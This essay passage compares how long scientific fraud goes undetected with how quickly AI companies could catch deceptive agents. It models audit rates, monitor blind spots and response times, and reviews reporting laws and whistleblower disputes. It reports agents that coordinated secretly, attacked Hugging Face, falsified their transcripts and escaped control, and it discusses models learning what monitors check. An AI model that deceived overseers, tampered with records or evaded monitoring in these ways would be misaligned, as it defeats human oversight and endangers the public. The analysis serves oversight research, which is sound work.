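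Ziani kept looking and decided that the main result was too strong for selective reporting to explain. If a treatment has no effect and researchers try 20 independent analyses, they have a 64% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05, but only about a 0.02% chance of one below 0.00001. Ziani wrote up her criticism. According to part of her statement, reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *And yet more on data manipulation affair* (2023), her three dissertation committee members "never engaged with the content" and instead told her that the criticism didn't belong in a dissertation. The adviser and committee might describe these events differently.

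The evidence reached Harvard by another route, through Data Colada, a blog by the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson. In 2021 they examined Gino's studies with a group of early-career researchers, and that fall they gave Harvard Business School a report on four of the studies, according to Data Colada's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023). The early-career researchers chose to remain anonymous, according to the fourth post in the series. Harvard investigated, concluded that Gino had committed misconduct and put her on unpaid leave for two years. Data Colada published its evidence in June 2023.

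The earliest disputed paper came out in 2012. About six years later, Ziani told her adviser of her doubts, and it was another three years before anyone at Harvard with the power to act heard of the problem. A better reporting system might have shortened those three years, but perhaps not by much, because Ziani had no evidence of fabrication in 2018.

Gino sued Harvard in August 2023 and also sued the three bloggers for defamation. Poets & Quants (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the defamation claims but let her argue that Harvard had broken its contract with her. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, and a spokesperson told Fox News that the university had not revoked anyone's tenure in recent decades.

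In November 2026 the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims, which canceled a trial set for December. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, notes that the judge did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct. He found that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis".

Gino has asked the court to reconsider its ruling on the contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that one of her arguments concerns Harvard's six-year limit on allegations. Three of the four papers were more than six years old when Harvard received the complaint, but it allowed allegations about them because she had cited them more recently. For the fourth paper, she says Harvard relied on a timeline of computer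 files that its own expert disputed.

A strict time limit would protect many long-lasting frauds. In the 48-month model used earlier for retractions, 22% of fabricated papers would still be undetected after six years.

Harvard has its own defamation claim, alleging that Gino gave the university a falsified dataset to clear her name. In October 2023 she wrote on her website that Harvard had used the wrong file in its investigation and that she had found the correct one. Harvard says she fabricated that file and put it on her laptop, as Simonsohn explains in *Metadata Falsificada* (2026). The court has yet to rule on this claim or on Harvard's allegation that she destroyed evidence.

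The lawsuit also made Harvard's 1,288-page report public, including an analysis of what investigators say was the original data for a 2020 study. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, compared that data with the version posted online and concluded that Data Colada had correctly worked out how somebody altered the numbers.

A co-author, Adam Grant, prompted another comparison of this kind. He asked Data Colada to check data from his work with Gino, then obtained an earlier file from a research assistant who had helped with one of their experiments, in which teams folded T-shirts. Data Colada's *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) reports that 159 participants appeared in both files and that the T-shirt counts differed for 29 of them. The assistant warned that some entries in the earlier file might have been corrected later. Data Colada argues that small, random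 corrections could not explain the differences, which it presents as evidence of fraud. The experiment took place in 2010, more than 16 years before anyone publicly compared the two files.

People who expose fraud may face threats as well as lawsuits. Data Colada planned to publish evidence of fabrication in a different researcher's paper in January 2019, but the day before the planned date, the bloggers received an email they took as a possible death threat. Simonsohn (2024) published the evidence in *The Impersonator* almost five and a half years later, in June 2024. All three bloggers were established professors by then. A graduate student who saw what happened to them could reasonably decide to say nothing.

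### Which forms of oversight shorten which delay

The strongest evidence is for access to original records. Carlisle found far more false data in submitted trials after *Anaesthesia* began routinely requesting patient spreadsheets. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that a language model judged automated research more accurately when it also had the logs and code.

Records can shorten both stages of delay. They give people more chances to notice a problem, and they let someone with a vague doubt check it quickly, as LaCour's critics did in two days. But they help little if nobody looks at them, as with Stapel's data files, which many of his co-authors had for years.

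The next measure is a body that has to act on a warning. It can shorten only the time from suspicion to action, but that was the longer stage in most of the ten cases. Nobody had to answer the letter that questioned Fujii's data in 2000, and 12 years passed before journal editors set his former institutions a deadline in 2012. A committee then reported within three months. However, Toho University had already dismissed Fujii, so the institutions had less reason to protect him. No one has tested deadlines in a controlled way.

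Universities may be the wrong institutions to rely on for finding fraud by their own researchers. Neuroskeptic (2011), in *Who Should Catch Fraud?*, points out that undetected fraud doesn't harm a university's reputation and that fraudsters are often the stars of their departments. Universities therefore investigate when somebody complains but rarely look for fraud themselves.

A deadline also has to suit the speed of the deception. If a rule had forced someone to stop the work within 90 days of the first recorded suspicion, Fujii's fraud would have lasted about seven and a half years instead of 19. Poisson's would have been only five months shorter, because nearly all of its 13 years came before the first recorded suspicion. The rule would have made no difference to OpenAI's agents, because the company stopped them after 54 days.

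I would put protected inside reporting third, were it not for a gap in the evidence that makes its exact place uncertain.

Insiders discover many frauds, but this doesn't show that protecting insiders makes them report sooner. The best available figures on that are the survey results for hotlines and whistleblower rewards, which have all the problems described above. A reporting channel can also fail because people don't trust it, as at Tilburg, where the confidential adviser was the head of the university.

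Protection would probably do most to shorten the period when someone has a doubt but nobody with power knows about it. That period lasted about three years in Gino's case and at least five in Stapel's. Protection would help less with frauds that no colleague suspects.

Outside readers have the most uneven record. They challenged the *Lancet* paper within six days and the altered Alzheimer's images after 16 years. They mainly shorten the time to first suspicion, when somebody urgently needs to use or check a result. Readers who publish their doubts can also speed up the response, as happened with the STAP papers, but they risk being sued.

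Random audits rank last on current evidence, although they are the only one of the five that requires no prior suspicion. Surprise audits are associated with the largest proportional difference in the fraud examiners' survey, but they are not necessarily random, since a manager may order one because something looks wrong. In research, routine audits missed Poisson's false entries for 13 years, and Tilburg has not reported whether its annual checks find fraud any sooner.

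But those audits were small and often relied on records that the person being audited controlled. Larger audits using independent records might work much better, especially against deceptions like the one in the Alzheimer's paper, where the evidence was visible but nobody had a reason to look. Bik checked 20,621 papers by eye for duplicated images, so a journal could check a random sample of its own papers.

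## What delays to expect in the oversight of capable AI systems

One person can check a sample of a journal's papers by eye, but AI agents produce far more work than a journal publishes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calculates that agents on Anthropic's main internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Too few cases have been documented to measure how long deception by such agents usually lasts, but a rough calculation can show what the delay in detecting it depends on.

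### From a monthly rate to a number of acts

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance that a deception remains undetected after *t* months is e^(−λ*t*). This equals 0.5 at the median delay, so λ is 0.693 divided by that delay. The 28-month median for falsified papers in prominent journals gives a λ of about 0.025 a month. At that rate, 23% of falsified papers would remain unretracted after five years and 5% after ten. The median measures time to retraction, so somebody may have detected the fraud sooner.

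A rate per month is hard to apply to AI agents, because they do so much more in a month than a scientist does. Counting acts works better. If overseers audit a share *a* of all acts at random, and recognize a share *d* of the deceptions they audit, each deceptive act has a chance *ad* of detection. The expected number of deceptive acts, up to and including the first one detected, is

1/(*ad*).

If *a* is 1% and *d* is 50%, that is 200 acts. Both values are illustrative, as are the speeds that follow.

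A clerk who falsifies 50 records a year would take four years to reach 200. A group of 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's main message board, would reach 200 deceptive acts in ten minutes if each committed one an hour. About one time in 20, more than 600 acts would go undetected before the first was caught, which would take the clerk more than 12 years and the agents more than half an hour.

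Agents that deceive someone every hour are an extreme case. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. If each acted once a minute and one act in 100,000 was deceptive, the first detection would take about 11 hours on average.

But the agents keep working until somebody stops them. OpenAI stopped its agents 54 days after an internal team first saw their message board. At 1,200 deceptive acts an hour, agents could commit about 1.6 million more in that time.

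| Time from detection to stopping the agents | Further deceptive acts |
|---|---|
| 54 days | 1,555,200 |
| 1 week | 201,600 |
| 2.5 hours | 3,000 |
| 30 minutes | 600 |

Auditing ten times as many acts would prevent about 180 deceptive acts by these agents, while cutting the response time from 54 days to 2.5 hours would prevent more than 1.5 million. Auditing matters more for the clerk, whom ten times as many audits would expose 3.6 years sooner, while the faster response would prevent only about seven false records. Reforms that work against slow human fraud may therefore do little about fast agents unless they also shorten the response time.

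### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that overseers have some chance of recognizing each deception. A type of deception that their checks can never expose will continue indefinitely, and the company's average delay won't reflect it.

It also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the deception. Ten such audits, each with a 50% chance, would expose a deception 99.9% of the time, but a monitor that can recognize only half of all deceptions will still miss the other half after a thousand audits. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, which is most likely when both are copies of one model. In that case, adding a second monitor that makes different mistakes would help more than running extra audits with the first.

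The hazard rate may also fall as AI systems learn what their overseers check. If it starts at λ and declines continuously at a rate *k*, the share of deceptions that nobody ever detects is e^(−λ/*k*). With a λ of 0.025 a month and a decline of 5% a month, that share is 61%. There is some evidence that AI systems can adapt in this way. Pistillo and colleagues note that models increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", which its developers had trained to misbehave. Developers could make this worse by training a model not to repeat each deception they detect, because the deceptions that remain will be the ones their checks miss.

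The average detection delay is also of little use when a single act could do all the damage, such as approving the release of an unsafe model or weakening the monitoring of other agents. If auditors check 1% of acts and recognize half of the deceptive ones they check, a single deceptive act has a 0.5% chance of being detected. Auditing every act would raise that chance only to 50%, and the audit might still come too late to prevent the damage.

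Companies still reserve most decisions of this kind for people. But in one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favor one option chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agents' influence is unclear.

### How companies monitor their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI monitors to read their internal agents' transcripts, mostly after the work is done. Reviewers then look at a small selection of what the monitors flag.

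OpenAI's system checks coding agents' actions and written reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session, according to a March 2026 report by IT Brief UK. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but this figure describes the coding agents. Two months later, the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face began exchanging notes, and OpenAI was not using these monitors on their tests.

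A running monitor can flag problems very quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe a later OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. OpenAI killed the run 2.5 hours after that, so even in this case most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in a thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarize these, and people review about 50 a week. People therefore read roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. Anthropic reports that these reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript's creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

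If the filters chose at random, a flagged transcript would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filters are supposed to pick out serious cases, so those should have a much higher chance, but Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags worth reading, reviewers would need almost two years to get through them at 50 a week, although a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

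*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that outsiders can't judge how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems work. Both companies test their monitors on invented transcripts that contain misconduct. Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones pass the later filters and reach a person. If the monitor flagged 90% of the transcripts and the filters kept a fifth of those, people would see only 18% of the total. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees had noticed, which is weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection.

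Companies could measure the human reviewers in the same way. Airport security managers in the United States project pictures of weapons onto X-ray screens and count how many the screeners spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout agents' work and counting those that get past both monitors and people. They acknowledge that reviewers may be more alert when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers catch real flaws.

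A planted flaw can also reveal a place where no monitor is running. Anthropic had such a gap for about 11 months, and a single planted request could have exposed it on the first day, though the gap concerned misuse by people rather than deception by agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors who were rating its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access without these filters. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off their logs, so finding suspicious requests later required going back to the raw transcripts.

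### Why delays might be shorter than in science

The best reason for optimism is that investigators can have a nearly complete record, as METR eventually had of the agents' message board. Overseers can also repeat an AI system's work under identical conditions, which nobody could do with a human fraudster such as Diederik Stapel. If a model falsifies a record in 1% of runs, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once, provided the model doesn't recognize the test.

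Companies can afford to have monitors read every session, but close reading is still expensive. METR's investigation used about $300 of computing per transcript. At that price, reading all of Anthropic's transcripts as closely would cost at least $15 billion a week. A company has to use a quicker check first, so it will detect crude misconduct much faster than misconduct that only a careful investigator would recognize.

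In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) cautiously argues that people can oversee AI systems doing alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He writes that "we have a real shot" at automating this research safely, but that there are many ways to fail. He is more hopeful about experimental work than about conceptual arguments, because experiments give researchers clearer feedback about whether an idea is right.

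Some superhuman work is easy to check. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 88 hours, the agents generated 130 billion tokens of text, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person at least 3,500 years to read. A proof-checking program verified the result, so nobody needs to read it all. If AI systems can put more of their work in a form that a program can check, the amount they produce will matter much less.

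### Why they might be longer

Safety research often has no equivalent of a proof checker. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none was trying to sabotage the work. Many research tasks lack clear criteria for success, so a person can't easily tell a good answer from one that only looks good. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a company could monitor its agents' conduct perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

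A reader raised a related objection in a comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that people can eventually judge whether AI has become more capable from revenue or industrial output, but can judge whether it is aligned only by fallible human opinion. Surgisphere's critics could call hospitals and compare death counts, but people checking a false claim that a model is safe may have no such outside source, and the first contrary evidence could be an accident.

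*AI safety seems hard to measure* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares this difficulty with doping in cycling. Lance Armstrong appeared to compete honestly while using banned drugs. Likewise, a developer whose AI system passes a safety test may not know whether the system behaves well or has become good at appearing to. There was little direct evidence then of AI systems hiding misconduct from their overseers, and there is now a good deal more.

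The US Anti-Doping Agency relied heavily on former teammates' testimony when it banned Armstrong in 2012, after years in which drug tests had failed to stop him. AI agents have so far been poor substitutes for such teammates, since METR found none that alerted a person during the attack on Hugging Face. They are also replacing people who might have spoken up. OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 workdays of agent labor for each human workday in November 2026. If each knowledgeable colleague has an independent 10% chance of reporting a fraud, a team of five has a 41% chance of reporting it, compared with 10% for one person working with agents.

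The complete record may not be reliable either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that agents falsified parts of their transcripts during the Hugging Face incident, so a record that agents cannot write to would be much safer evidence.

### What companies have to report

Legal deadlines can shorten the time from suspicion to action, but they start only when a company knows of an incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour limit. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious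 cybersecurity breach is five days.

These limits are much shorter than OpenAI's 54 days. If a 15-day limit had applied from the day its internal team saw the message board, the report would have been due a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the California definition probably would not have covered the board at that stage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Staff who see an early warning will seldom know that it meets that standard.

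Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go further by letting federal officials issue emergency orders. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules still mostly do not require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents.

Disputes over what OpenAI disclosed show why it matters which date a delay is measured from. In a letter of 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Researchers believed that the company had known about one of these websites, a German one, by June.

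California sued OpenAI in November under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it later refused to give investigators details of every known incident. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the number of incidents is right, the few with published timelines are a small and possibly unusual sample.

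### Employees who report

In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about how hard it was for them to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that they blamed confidentiality agreements.

California's 2025 act forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious public danger to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These measures could help keep warnings from going unanswered, as the early ones about Stapel did. However, the act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed agents exchanging messages might not qualify.

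A dispute at OpenAI has tested how safe employees feel. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations, but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company said the decision followed an investigation and was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

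The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

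The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that holds records of security flaws and stolen credentials needs rules about who may share them, and it may have evidence that it can't publish. But employees don't see that evidence either when they decide whether to speak. The three wrote that colleagues were already afraid to speak, and Forlini reports continuing controversy among the staff. An auditor such as METR, which could read only the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, will learn less if employees conclude that talking to it could get them fired, even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals.

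### Delays for different kinds of deception

No single estimate would fit all AI deception. The ranges below are rough judgments, and most of them depend on one or two cases.

| Type of deception | Time to first suspicion | Time from suspicion to action |
|---|---|---|
| Crude misconduct under a working monitor | Minutes to hours | Hours to a week |
| Misconduct where no monitor is running | Weeks to a year | Days to months |
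| A plausible but false research result | Weeks to years | Weeks to months |
| Deception that the checks cannot recognize | Unknown | Unknown |

The first row is based on Anthropic's weekly reviews and the OpenAI case that ended in under three hours. The second is based on the message board, which an internal team noticed after 14 days, and the 11-month gap in Anthropic's filters. Both companies have since had reason to look for similar gaps, so future ones may be shorter.

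Scientific fraud is a better guide to the second column of delays than to the first. Software can detect a strange action far sooner than a journal reader can notice a strange graph, but people still decide whether a warning is serious, and they can dismiss it for the same reasons Bell Labs managers did. That may change if companies let AI systems stop other agents without waiting for a person. Pistillo and colleagues expect long review times to push companies to do this. Responses would be faster, but they would depend on an AI system that may share the agents' blind spots.

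The third row is the most speculative because it is based on the record of science and on the assumption that overseers will rerun at least some experiments.
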